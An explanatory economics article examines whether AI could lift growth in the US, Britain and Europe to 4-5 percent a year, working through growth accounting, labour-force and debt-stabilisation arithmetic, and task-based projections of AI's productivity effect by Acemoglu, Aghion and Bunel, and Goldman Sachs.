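# Can AI raise growth in Western economies to 4 or 5 percent a year, and what growth would transformative AI imply?

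## Growth rates and what rich economies have achieved

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a year, and real GDP growth is its yearly percentage change after removing inflation. In rich Western economies, such as the United States, the euro area and the United Kingdom, real growth is now about 1 to 2 percent a year. Some people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to raise it well above that. Growth of 4 to 5 percent would matter a great deal in practice, because at roughly 4 percent the United States could hold its public debt steady without raising taxes or cutting spending. Some heads of AI companies expect 10 to 20 percent.

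A single year is a poor guide to sustained growth because growth varies widely from year to year. In *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which forecasts the budget and the economy for the US Congress, gave only a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 would be between 0.5 and 3.9 percent. Sustained growth here therefore means an average over at least ten years.

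### Where growth comes from

An economy produces more when people work more hours or when each hour yields more. Output per hour worked is labour productivity, and since GDP equals hours multiplied by output per hour, it follows that

GDP growth ≈ growth of hours worked + growth of output per hour.

The exact formula is (1 + GDP growth) = (1 + hours growth) × (1 + productivity growth). At the rates relevant here, adding the two growth rates instead changes the result by about a hundredth of a percentage point. An increase in growth from 2 to 3 percent is a rise of one percentage point. Forecasters often count workers instead of hours, and then the second term uses growth in output per worker.

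This is true by definition, with or without AI. Only human hours count, so the output of a factory with no staff raises output per hour for the country as a whole. AI that replaces workers can raise productivity without raising GDP. If output per hour rises by 4 percent and total hours fall by 4 percent because the people replaced find no other work, GDP hardly changes. Something like this happened in the United States in 2009, when productivity rose by 3.6 percent while the economy shrank, because employers cut hours faster than output fell.

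GDP per person, the usual rough measure of living standards, can grow at a different rate from total GDP. A growing population raises total GDP without necessarily making anyone better off. Japan is the standard example of the reverse. Its working-age population has shrunk since the 1990s and its total GDP has grown weakly, but output per hour has held up relatively well. Total GDP is the relevant measure for public debt, because governments tax the whole economy.

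Productivity growth has sources of its own. One is capital deepening, an increase in the equipment, buildings and software available for each hour of work. What remains, once the extra capital and any change in workers' skills have had their due, is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to labour and capital combined. Better technology raises it, and so does better organisation. The European Commission's *2024 Ageing Report. Underlying Assumptions and Projection Methodologies* (2023) projects growth with the textbook formula for this, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

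Y = A × K^a × H^(1−a)

Here Y is output, K capital, H hours and A total factor productivity. The exponent *a* is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, about a third in most rich economies. In growth rates the formula becomes

growth of output per hour = TFP growth + *a* × growth of capital per hour.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the US agency that measures productivity, does this accounting for American private business outside farming. Its *Contributions to labor productivity growth* shows that output per hour rose by 3.3 percent a year from 1997 to 2005. Capital deepening contributed 1.3 percentage points, a more skilled and experienced workforce 0.2, and TFP 1.7 (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). From 2005 to 2018, output per hour rose by 1.4 percent a year, with 0.7 points from capital deepening, 0.3 from the workforce and 0.4 from TFP.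 Slower TFP growth accounted for most of the slowdown.

TFP growth also causes capital deepening, because better technology makes new equipment more profitable and firms buy more of it. If capital eventually grows as fast as output, the formula gives long-run productivity growth of TFP growth divided by (1 − *a*). With a capital share of one third, each point of TFP growth eventually adds 1.5 points to productivity growth. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official fiscal forecaster, has a growth model with the same feature. In a scenario in its *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), an extra 0.3 points of TFP growth leads to about 0.1 points of extra capital deepening. The rule of thumb assumes a fixed capital share, which thorough automation might change.

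### What 4 to 5 percent would require

How much productivity growth a country needs depends first on its workforce, and workforces in rich countries have nearly stopped growing.

Growth in the US potential labour force, meaning the number of people who would be working or looking for work in normal conditions, has slowed abruptly. It was 2.5 to 2.8 percent in every year of the 1970s and about 1.4 percent a year in the 1990s. *Labor force growth, breakeven employment, and potential GDP growth* (2026), a Federal Reserve note by the economists Seth Murray and Ivan Vidangos, puts it at 0.75 percent in 2025 and 0.04 percent in 2026. Murray and Vidangos attribute the near-standstill to low net immigration and ageing, and call it unprecedented in recent American history. Growth was 1.2 percent as recently as 2023 and could rise again if immigration recovers. The longer outlook is still weak. CBO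 projects that deaths will exceed births from 2030 and that the population will grow from 349 million in 2026 to 364 million in 2056, or about 0.14 percent a year.

Britain looks set for a similar slowdown, but later. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, projects that labour supply growth will slow from about 0.75 percent in 2026 to about a third of a percent a year over the medium term. The OBR expects no workforce growth over the next fifty years. In continental Europe, the workforce is set to shrink. *EU population to decline from 2029, east-west demographic divide widens* (Nuttall, 2026) reports a European Commission projection that the EU's population, most of which lives in the euro area, will peak at 453.3 million in 2029 and fall to around 445 million by 2050. The number of workers falls sooner and faster than the population, which is also ageing.

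GDP growth is approximately growth in hours worked plus growth in productivity. If hours grow by 0.3 percent a year, close to the British medium-term figure, GDP growth of 4 to 5 percent requires productivity growth of 3.7 to 4.7 percent. If hours are flat, as they may be in the United States, productivity must grow by the full 4 to 5 percent. If hours shrink by 0.3 percent a year, a round number used here to illustrate an ageing continental economy, productivity must grow by 4.3 to 5.3 percent.

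The task looks harder still in terms of TFP. If hours worked stay flat and capital's share of income is one third, labor productivity growth of 4 to 5 percent a year requires TFP growth of about 2.7 to 3.3 percent, once investment has had time to respond. In the BLS figures for American business, TFP grew fastest from 1960 to 1973, at 2.0 percent a year. It grew 0.5 percent a year over the business cycle from 2007 to 2019.

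### The American record

The data behind Murray and Vidangos's note allow a comparison of potential GDP across decades. Potential GDP is an estimate of what the economy could produce with labour and capital at their maximum sustainable use, so it excludes most of the effect of booms and recessions. Each decade's figure is the average of its yearly values.

| Period | Growth from employment (points) | Growth from output per worker (points) | Potential GDP growth (percent a year) |
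|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 1.7 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 1970s | 2.6 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 1980s | 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 1990s | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2000s | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2010s | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 2026 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The United States has sustained 4 percent growth within living memory, but its workforce was then growing by well over 1 percent a year. The largest contribution from output per worker in any year of the series was 3.1 points, in 1966. In the 1970s, potential output grew by more than 3 percent a year despite dismal productivity growth, because the baby boomers were reaching working age and a rising share of adults, especially women, took jobs. If employment grew as fast as it did then, today's productivity growth of about 1.4 percent would be enough for 4 percent GDP growth, but that would require an enormous rise in immigration.

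The better precedent for AI is the boom of 1995 to 2005, when American firms put computers and the internet to work. GDP growth peaked at about 4.7 percent in 1999. Over the eleven years as a whole, though, potential growth averaged 3.2 percent. Business output grew somewhat faster, by 3.7 percent a year from 1997 to 2005 according to BLS's *MFP, output, and combined inputs*, but that measure leaves out government and other slower-growing parts of the economy. (MFP, or multifactor productivity, is the agency's name for TFP.)

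Between 1994 and 2018, productivity growth in nonfarm business exceeded 3.7 percent only in 1999, 2002 and 2003, according to BLS's *Labor productivity growth*. For GDP to grow 4 to 5 percent a year for a decade with today's workforce, average productivity growth would have to be about as high as in the best individual years of the computer boom, or higher. After the boom, productivity growth slowed. It averaged 1.4 percent a year from 2007 to 2019, compared with 2.1 percent since 1947, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business sector labor productivity grew 1.9 percent in 2019*.

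### Catch-up in Europe and Japan

Rich countries outside the United States have grown faster than this. Japan and much of Western Europe grew by more than 4 percent a year for long stretches after the Second World War. Britain was not among the fastest-growing economies of the period, but its output per hour rose by 3.8 percent a year between 1946 and 1973. With a little growth in hours worked, that would be enough for economic growth of 4 percent.

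But these economies were catching up. In 1950 the United States was at the technological frontier, using the most productive methods available, and most of Europe and Japan were far behind. A country that is behind can buy machines designed elsewhere and copy proven factory methods. Where war has destroyed capital, or there was little to begin with, each new machine adds a lot to output. Workers also move from small farms into industry, where an hour of work produces far more. These changes raise growth for a few decades, but the effect fades as the gap closes.

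The OBR chose not to base even its optimistic scenario on the post-war period, and instead models a return to the TFP growth of the decades before the 2008 financial crisis. It explains in a footnote that post-war conditions were historically specific, with rebuilding, more room for catching up, and an international environment unusually favourable to growth. Some European countries still trail the United States in output per hour, so they can still gain a little growth by catching up. The frontier economy cannot grow by copying others, so AI would have to advance the frontier itself, and do so faster than electricity, the car or the computer did.

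Britain has the longest record to judge that against. The OBR divides this record into eras and gives the trend growth of output per hour in each.

| Era | Growth of UK output per hour (percent a year) |
|---|---|
| 1761–1800 | −0.1 |
| 1801–1830 | 0.5 |
| 1831–1859 | 1.2 |
| 1860–1884 | 1.8 |
| 1885–1913 | 0.9 |
| 1919–1939 | 1.3 |
| 1946–1973 | 3.8 |
| 1975–2007 | 2.3 |
| 2009–2025 | 0.4 |

Only the post-war era comes close to the required rate. The last figure is probably too low. In September 2026 the Office for National Statistics changed how it estimates hours worked, mainly by assuming that people take the holiday they are entitled to. This lowered estimated hours and raised estimated British productivity growth for 2010 to 2024 from 0.4 to 1.0 percent a year. Growth of output per worker barely changed (from 0.6 to 0.7 percent), and neither did GDP growth, so the revision makes the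 slowdown look milder but does not mean the country is richer. Since a change of method can move measured productivity growth this much, differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence.

Official forecasters expect growth to stay close to its recent rate. CBO projects that US growth will average 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. This already includes some benefit from AI, since CBO (2026) expects wider use of generative AI to speed up productivity growth, while slow growth of the labour supply holds back the overall rate. The OBR expects British growth of about 1.5 percent a year over both the next five years and the next fifty. In the White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026), the Trump administration forecasts faster growth of 3.0 percent a year over the eleven-year budget window. That would be remarkable with a stagnant workforce, but it is still a full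 percentage point below 4 percent.

### From rates to levels

Growth rates compound, and most people have weak intuitions about compounding. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) suggest first deciding how much richer a country could plausibly be in fifteen years, then working out the yearly growth rate that implies. Doubling output in that time, for example, takes growth of 4.7 percent a year.

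| Growth rate (percent a year) | Output after 10 years (today = 1) | Output after 15 years (today = 1) | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.35 | 35 |
| 4 | 1.48 | 1.80 | 18 |
| 4.7 | 1.58 | 2.0 | 15 |
| 5 | 1.63 | 2.1 | 14 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| 15 | 4.0 | 8.1 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 6.2 | 15 | 3.8 |
| 30 | 14 | 51 | 2.6 |

Growth of 10 percent a year would make the economy about four times as large as today's after fifteen years, while 20 percent would make it about fifteen times as large. Moll and Imas add that growth would not jump to its new rate overnight, and a slow start means later growth must be faster to reach the same output. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five of the fifteen years, it must average 6.1 percent a year over the remaining ten for output to double by the end.

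Many studies estimate how much AI will raise the level of GDP by some date but don't give a growth rate. These estimates can be compared with a baseline, the path GDP would take without AI's effect, which for the United States is usually growth of about 2 percent a year. Over ten years, output grows by a factor of 1.48 at 4 percent and 1.22 at 2 percent, so the faster economy ends up 21 percent larger. At 5 percent, it ends up 34 percent larger. A projection therefore has to put GDP 21 to 34 percent above the baseline after ten years to imply sustained growth of 4 to 5 percent. Against Britain's lower baseline of 1.5 percent, the gap is 28 to 40 percent.

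Few official scenarios come close to growth of 4 or 5 percent a year. In the OBR's higher-productivity case, British GDP is almost 17 percent above its baseline in 2075–76, half a century away.

A rise in GDP can also be a level effect, a one-time gain that lifts the growth rate only while it is under way. If AI makes an economy 10 percent more productive over ten years, growth runs at about 3 percent instead of 2 for that decade and then returns to 2. The economy remains permanently larger than it would otherwise have been, but keeping growth at 3 percent would require further productivity gains.

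### Transformative AI and explosive growth

Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. This definition is vague about yearly growth. In the British figures, output per hour grew by 0.5 percent a year in the early nineteenth century, and its growth rate never reached 2 percent before the First World War. The Industrial Revolution had an enormous effect because growth, which had been close to zero, continued for two hundred years.

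Some economists prefer a definition that can be checked against data, and call AI transformative if it raises TFP growth to several times its historical average. In American business, that average was 1.1 percent a year from 1948 to 2018. If TFP growth tripled to 3.3 percent and investment responded as it usually does, labor productivity would grow by about 5 percent a year. By this standard, AI that sustained 5 percent growth in an economy with a flat workforce would just qualify as transformative.

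Explosive growth is a far stronger claim. It means growth well beyond anything a rich country has experienced. A common threshold is 30 percent a year, at which output doubles about every two years and eight months. The predictions of 10 to 20 percent are below that threshold, but still several times the rate at which the American economy's potential has grown in any decade since 1960.

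## The growth rate that would stabilise public debt

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told a G20 meeting in 2026 that the world is awash in debt and that growth is the only way out. The growth a country would need to stabilise its debt depends on how much it owes, what interest it pays and how far its budget is from balance.

### The debt equation

Economists measure public debt as a ratio to GDP. Debt grows because the government pays interest on what it already owes, and because it spends more on everything else than it collects. This second part is the primary deficit, meaning government spending other than interest, minus revenue. If D is debt, r the average interest rate and P the primary deficit, then

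D (this year) = (1 + r) × D (last year) + P

Over the same year GDP grows by a factor of 1 + g. Dividing both sides by this year's GDP, and writing d for the debt ratio and p for the primary deficit as a share of GDP, gives

d (this year) = d (last year) × (1 + r)/(1 + g) + p

and after subtracting last year's ratio,

change in d = p + d (last year) × (r − g)/(1 + g).

The rates r and g can be real or nominal, as long as both are the same kind, because inflation cancels out. The difference r − g is the interest-growth gap. When it is negative, GDP grows faster than interest accumulates, and a government can run some primary deficit every year without its debt ratio rising. Setting the change to zero gives the growth rate that holds the ratio steady:

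g = (p + d × r)/(d − p).

The equation leaves out a few other things that affect debt, such as loans the government makes or assets it sells, but these are usually small over a decade.

A steady debt ratio differs from solvency. A government is solvent if its future primary surpluses, discounted at the interest rate it pays, add up to at least what it owes today. If the interest rate is above the growth rate, a government needs a permanent primary surplus to hold the ratio steady, and running one makes it solvent. If the interest rate is below the growth rate, this test no longer applies, because the government can keep rolling over its debt as long as lenders accept such a rate. Debt can also keep growing while the ratio is steady. With real growth of 4 percent and inflation of 2 percent, American federal debt could rise by almost $2 trillion in a year and remain the same share of GDP. Growth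 has to be faster still to lower the ratio, which would leave room to borrow in the next war or recession.

### The American sum

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, discussed Bessent's claim in the podcast episode *Can AI Help the U.S. ‘Grow’ Its Way Out of Debt?* The host, Rebecca Patterson, started from federal debt of about 100 percent of GDP, a primary deficit of 2.6 percent, a real interest rate of 1.4 percent and growth of 2 percent. She concluded that growth would have to double and stay at that rate for a decade. Her guest Natasha Sarin, head of the Yale Budget Lab, a federal policy research centre, put the necessary rate "in the fours".

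With these figures, the equation also gives a required growth rate of (2.6 + 1.4)/(1 − 0.026), or 4.1 percent. A year's interest raises debt from 100 to 101.4. After the economy grows by 4.1 percent, that debt equals 97.4 percent of GDP, and new borrowing of 2.6 percent of GDP brings it back to 100 percent.

The 1.4 percent is an average over all outstanding debt, and new borrowing costs more. CBO expects the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds to rise from 4.1 percent in 2026 to 4.4 percent from 2031, according to *CBO’s February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a group that campaigns for smaller deficits. After inflation of 2 percent, that is a real rate of 2.1 to 2.4 percent. If the government paid a real rate of 2.2 percent on all its debt, growth would have to be 4.9 percent.

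At a debt ratio near 100 percent, each extra percentage point on the interest rate adds about a point to the growth rate needed to stabilise debt, and so does each extra 1 percent of GDP in the primary deficit. Tax rises or spending cuts worth 1 percent of GDP would lower the required growth rate from 4.1 to about 3 percent.

All this assumes that the primary deficit is a fixed share of GDP. Faster growth would probably alter that share by raising tax revenue and changing government spending on pensions, health care and people who lose their jobs. Estimating the net effect requires simulations of the whole budget.

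### Where American debt is heading

CBO projects that, under current law, federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 120 percent in 2036, passing the 1946 record of 106 percent by 2030. Its longer projection, summarised in American Action Forum's *CBO Projects Troubling Long-Term Budget Outlook*, shows debt reaching 144 percent in 2046 and 175 percent in 2056.

Ageing and health costs play a large part in this. Social Security and the big health programmes cost 11.2 percent of GDP in 2026 and 14.1 percent in 2056. But revenue also rises, from 17.5 to 18.8 percent of GDP, and other non-interest spending falls from about 8.8 to 6.9 percent, so the primary deficit shrinks slightly. The overall deficit widens from 5.8 to 9.1 percent of GDP because interest payments more than double, from 3.3 to 6.9 percent, as the government borrows to pay interest and then owes interest on that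 borrowing.

CBO also projects that the average nominal interest rate on federal debt will exceed nominal growth by 2031 and that the difference will keep widening afterwards, according to Brookings' *An update on the federal budget outlook*. From then on, the debt ratio would rise even if the primary budget were in balance.

These projections assume current law, but Congress tends to extend tax cuts that are due to expire. Assuming it does so again and spending follows a more realistic path, Brookings projects debt of 211 percent of GDP in 2056. CRFB's alternative scenario puts debt at 131 percent of GDP in 2036, instead of 120 percent. It assumes that Congress extends the tax cuts and revives health insurance subsidies, and that courts strike down many recent tariffs. The Supreme Court has since struck down some of them.

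Brookings calculates that, without faster growth, keeping debt at 99 percent of GDP in 2056 would take permanent tax rises or spending cuts of 2.33 percent of GDP, starting in 2027. That is about $707 billion a year in today's economy, or 14 percent of all federal tax revenue. Roughly two extra percentage points of growth, sustained for decades, would therefore have the same effect on the debt as raising every federal tax by a seventh.

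### If interest rates rise with growth

The calculations so far hold the interest rate fixed while growth doubles, but economic theory suggests that faster growth would probably raise it. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and firms that see profitable uses for AI compete to borrow. In the standard growth model, the real interest rate equals a constant for people's impatience plus θ times the growth rate of consumption per person, where θ measures how strongly people prefer smooth consumption over time. If θ is 1, interest rates eventually rise one for one with growth. Many economists think θ is higher, in which case interest rates would eventually rise by more than growth does.

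Suppose that American growth rises above 2 percent and the real interest rate rises by the same amount from 1.4 percent, so that it stays 0.6 points below growth. The primary deficit adds 2.6 points to the debt ratio each year, and the gap between interest and growth lowers it by only about 0.6. The ratio therefore climbs by about 2 points a year whether growth is 2 percent or 10, and no growth rate holds it near its present level while the primary deficit lasts. In theory it would eventually level off at more than 400 percent of GDP, but it is hard to imagine lenders still accepting an interest rate below the growth rate at that point.

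The table applies the debt equation for ten years, starting from a ratio of 100 percent and keeping the primary deficit at 2.6 percent of GDP.

| Growth (percent a year) | Debt ratio after ten years, real interest rate stays at 1.4 percent | Interest rate rises by half of the extra growth | Interest rate rises one for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 3 | 110 | 115 | 120 |
| 4 | 101 | 110 | 120 |
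| 5 | 93 | 105 | 120 |
| 10 | 63 | 87 | 120 |

The first row happens to match CBO's figure for 2036, although CBO projects a somewhat smaller primary deficit and rising interest rates. In the middle case, where interest rates rise by half as much as growth, holding the debt ratio at 100 percent requires growth of about 6.3 percent.

The 3 percent row also applies to a level effect of 10 percent spread over the decade. Debt would end the decade at 110 percent of GDP instead of 120, but once growth returned to 2 percent, it would again rise by about 2 points a year.

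A higher market rate affects only the debt that governments issue or refinance. American government debt has an average of 5.8 years left to maturity, and British debt 13.3 years, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2026). A sudden rise in growth would therefore outpace the rise in interest costs for several years. But two IMF economists, Dabla-Norris and Valdes (2026), point out in *Rising Sovereign Yields Raise the Fiscal Stakes* that this protection is weakening in several advanced economies, where governments are refinancing more of their debt at shorter maturities.

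The average ten-year government bond yield in the Group of Seven rose by more than a percentage point between February and September 2026. Dabla-Norris and Valdes count AI-related growth expectations among the causes, along with oil prices, persistent inflation, investment demand and heavy government borrowing. Governments may therefore already be paying higher interest because investors expect faster growth, before any of that growth has raised their tax revenue.

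### Other countries

The table below uses comparable IMF budget figures for the other large economies, from the April 2026 edition. It shows gross debt at the end of 2025, the primary deficit in 2026, and the average interest-growth gap projected for 2026 to 2031. The fourth column shows how far growth would have to exceed the expected path to hold the debt ratio steady if the interest rate and the primary deficit stayed as they are.

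The last column adds the extra growth needed to a baseline growth rate of 1.8 percent for the United States (from CBO), 1.5 percent for Britain (from the OBR), and a round 1 percent for the rest. Its figures are approximate because they depend on these baselines, but the extra growth needed hardly does.

| Country | Debt (percent of GDP) | Primary deficit (percent of GDP) | Interest-growth gap (points) | Extra growth needed (points) | Growth needed (percent a year) |
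|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 123.9 | 3.7 | −0.2 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Germany | 62.9 | 2.8 | −1.0 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| France | 116.0 | 2.7 | −0.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| United Kingdom | 102.3 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Italy | 137.1 | −0.8 (surplus) | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Japan | 206.5 | 1.7 | −1.5 | −0.7 | 0.3 |

The American figure is higher than the 4.1 percent above because the IMF includes state and local governments and counts bonds held by federal trust funds. Both the debt and the deficit are larger under this definition.

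Growth of 4 percent is a poor guide to what countries outside the United States need to stabilise their debt. Italy and Japan have the highest debts in the table but need the least growth, Italy because it runs a primary surplus and Japan because it pays an interest rate well below its nominal growth rate. With Japan's debt at twice GDP, each point of that difference lowers the debt ratio by about 2 points a year. The IMF projects that the ratio will fall to 192.8 percent of GDP by 2031 despite continuing primary deficits. If interest rates rose enough to close a gap of 1.5 points, that would add about 3 points of GDP to Japan's debt ratio every year.

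Germany, by contrast, has so little debt that an extra percentage point of growth lowers its debt-to-GDP ratio by only 0.6 points a year. Its government loosened the constitutional debt limit in 2025 and has chosen to borrow for defence and infrastructure. The IMF projects that German debt will be 73.7 percent of GDP in 2031, still far below the French or American level, so Germany hardly needs 4.7 percent growth to stay solvent.

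The growth rates that would stabilise debt in France and Britain are well below 4 percent but still two to three times what forecasters expect. Both governments plan to close the gap by reducing their primary deficits. The IMF projects that France's primary deficit of 2.7 percent of GDP will become a surplus of 0.4 percent by 2031, and that Britain's deficit of 1.2 percent will become a surplus of 1.4 percent. If that happens, growth of around half a percent a year would hold either country's debt ratio steady. French governments have found such plans hard to carry out, and AI-driven growth would matter most in France if this plan fails too.

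Public debt in the euro area as a whole stood at 88.8 percent of GDP in June 2026, according to Eurostat's *Government debt at 88.8% of GDP in euro area* (2026). With the primary deficit of 1.6 percent of GDP that the IMF projects for 2026, growth has to exceed the interest rate by almost 2 percentage points to keep the debt ratio stable. The rise in bond yields since April makes this harder everywhere, because each extra point on the average interest rate adds about a point to the growth needed in every country in the table.

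### How rich countries reduced their debts after 1945

Fast growth helped the United States bring down a debt burden this large after the Second World War, as optimists often point out, but so did primary surpluses, inflation and artificially low interest rates. Federal debt fell from 106 percent of GDP in 1946 to 23 percent in 1974. The same factors helped Britain, where public debt fell from around 250 percent of GDP after the war to less than 50 percent by 1980.

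The Federal Reserve had agreed during the war to hold down the government's borrowing costs, and it kept long-term Treasury yields at or below 2.5 percent until 1951. Consumer prices rose by about 14 percent in 1947 alone, so people who had bought war bonds lost a good part of their savings in real terms. Later bursts of unexpected inflation, especially in the early 1970s, had the same effect on a smaller scale. For most of the period the government also collected more in taxes than it spent, excluding interest.

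The economists Julien Acalin and Laurence Ball measured how much these policies contributed in *Did the U.S. Really Grow Out of Its World War II Debt?* (2023). They recalculated the path of the debt as if the primary budget had balanced every year and neither the cap nor surprise inflation had reduced real interest rates. On these assumptions, debt falls only to 74 percent of GDP by 1974. Growth in excess of normal interest rates therefore accounts for 32 of the 83 points by which the ratio actually fell, or about two fifths. Surpluses, surprise inflation and capped rates account for the rest. The recalculated ratio starts rising again after 1980 and reaches 84 percent in 2022.

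Other countries relied even more on their creditors' losses. Carmen Reinhart and Belen Sbrancia, in *The Liquidation of Government Debt* (2015), found that real interest rates in advanced economies were negative about half the time between 1945 and 1980. Controls on moving money abroad and rules requiring banks to hold government bonds kept savers from avoiding these losses. Across twelve countries, they estimate that this saved governments between 1 and 5 percent of GDP a year in interest. In Japan, very high inflation wiped out most of the value of the war debt within a few years. In West Germany, the currency reform of 1948 left holders of the old government's bonds with almost nothing.

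Much of this would be hard to repeat. Investors can now move their money abroad, central banks have inflation targets, and a government that must refinance its debt every few years soon pays higher interest if it causes inflation. A government could still choose to run primary surpluses, and the primary balance makes a large difference to how much growth can reduce debt. With growth of 4 percent and a real interest rate of 1.4 percent, American debt would stay at about 100 percent of GDP for ten years if the primary deficit remained at 2.6 percent of GDP. If the primary budget were balanced, debt would fall to 78 percent of GDP over the same period.

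## Projections that add up savings task by task

Most economists who project AI's effect on growth over the next ten years use much the same calculation. They estimate what share of the economy's work AI will affect, estimate how much it will save on that work, and multiply. Growth of 4 to 5 percent a year would put American GDP 21 to 34 percent above its baseline after ten years, but most of the projections put it 1 to 19 percent above. The projections differ mainly because economists use different estimates of the share and the savings.

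### Hulten's theorem

A task-based model treats production as a long list of tasks, such as drafting a contract or stacking a shelf, that people or machines carry out. The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 how to get from savings on single tasks to the whole economy. If markets are competitive and the savings are small, then

TFP gain = share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving on them.

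Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2 percent of GDP and AI makes it 10 percent cheaper. The economy can then produce 0.2 percent more with the same workers and equipment. Cheaper bookkeeping will also change other prices and move some bookkeepers into other work, but this calculation can ignore those effects. In a competitive economy people already work roughly where they are worth most, so moving a few of them adds almost nothing. The result is also the same whether AI replaces the bookkeeper or helps the bookkeeper finish sooner.

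The formula holds labour and capital fixed. Once investment has responded, the gain in GDP is about 1.5 times the gain in TFP.

### Acemoglu's calculation

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used the formula to estimate AI's effect on the American economy over ten years.

Acemoglu starts with the share of work that AI could do. He uses ratings from Eloundou and colleagues, who had the language model GPT-4 rate about 19,000 tasks from a database of American occupations by how much of each AI could perform, including with software that developers might build on top of existing models. He keeps the tasks where AI could do more than half the work and weights them by workers' wages. These "exposed" tasks account for 20 percent of wages, which he takes to be their share of GDP.

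Svanberg and colleagues estimated that AI would pay for itself in only 23 percent of the computer vision tasks it could do. Acemoglu applies that figure to every kind of task AI could do, for lack of a better one, which leaves tasks that account for 4.6 percent of GDP.

For the saving on each task he averages two trials. In one, ChatGPT let people finish short writing tasks 40 percent faster, and in the other an AI assistant sped up customer service staff by 14 percent. The average, 27 percent, is a saving on labour costs only. Labour receives 53.5 percent of income in the industries concerned, so total costs fall by 14.4 percent. The result is

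0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066,

a TFP gain of 0.66 percent after ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Extra investment turns this into a GDP gain of about 1.2 percent, or at most about 1.6 percent if firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier waves of automation.

Changing one input at a time makes little difference. Including a trial in which programmers finished a coding task 56 percent faster raises the average labour saving to 36 percent and the TFP gain to 0.89 percent. Raising the share worth automating from 23 to 30 percent increases the TFP gain by about the same amount.

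Acemoglu regards even 0.66 percent as an upper bound. The trials used tasks that are easy for AI to learn because success is easy to see. He estimates that about 27 percent of exposed work is harder, because success depends on context and is difficult to measure, as in diagnosing a patient. He guesses that AI would save only 7 percent of labour costs on this work, half the customer service figure, which lowers the TFP gain to 0.53 percent. He also expects small firms to adopt AI slowly and firms of all sizes to spend years reorganising around it.

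*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, starts from the same ratings as Acemoglu but puts the share of work exposed to AI at 40 percent instead of 20. In those ratings, Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five categories. One was for tasks where AI could do 50 to 90 percent of the work, and for convenience they scored it 0.5. Acemoglu read the score as 50 percent of the work and dropped the whole category, because he counted only tasks above 50 percent. Arnon restores it and uses slightly different weights, which would also double Acemoglu's TFP gain, to about 1.3 percent.

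### The same formula with larger inputs

In *AI and Growth* (2024), the French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into Acemoglu's formula and got a result ten times as large. The table replaces his inputs with theirs one after another.

| Input changed | TFP gain after ten years (percent) |
|---|---|
| None (Acemoglu's inputs) | 0.7 |
| Exposed share of GDP, from 20 to 60 percent | 2.0 |
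| Share of it worth automating, from 23 to 50 percent | 4.3 |
| Saving on labour costs, from 27 to 40 percent | 6.4 |
| Labour's share of costs, from 53.5 to 57 percent | 6.8 |

The final figure is 0.68 percentage points a year. The estimate exceeds half a point only with all three of the large changes.

The change with the largest effect also has the weakest support. The 60 percent figure comes from a study that rated the abilities jobs require instead of the tasks they involve. Aghion and Bunel cite two task-by-task studies that found 18.5 and 19.9 percent. They then assume that AI saves 40 percent of labour costs wherever it is worth using, although the trials behind that figure covered only coding, writing and customer service. Combining a broad definition of exposure with savings from tasks that suit AI well probably overstates the gain.

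Their criticism of the share worth automating is stronger. They read Svanberg and colleagues' 23 percent as the share at current costs, so keeping it there for ten years means assuming that AI gets no cheaper. Computing costs had been falling by about 22 percent a year, and at that pace the share would reach about 50 percent in a decade. Acemoglu answers that computing is only part of the cost of using AI, and that programming and data don't become cheaper at the same rate.

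Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year from the formula, using the lowest and highest values they consider plausible for each input. They get a separate range of 0.8 to 1.3 points by assuming that AI will raise growth as much as two earlier technologies did. Labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 points in Europe when factories adopted electric motors in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom. This comparison relies on only two episodes and attributes the whole acceleration in each to a single technology.

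### Banks, official forecasters and the OECD

Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, economists at Goldman Sachs, published one of the best-known high estimates in 2023. They reckon that AI could automate about 25 percent of labour tasks in advanced economies and raise American productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year over ten years of widespread adoption. Goldman's own GDP forecast includes a much smaller boost from AI. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023), AI adds 0.1 points to American growth in 2027 in that forecast, rising to 0.4 points in 2034.

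Briggs and Kodnani expect most firms to take years to adopt AI. They also point out that underlying productivity growth tends to slow, and that the trend already includes gains from earlier digital technology, so adding the full AI effect to it would count some progress twice. Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) forecasts potential growth of 2.3 percent a year in the early 2030s, including the effect of AI.

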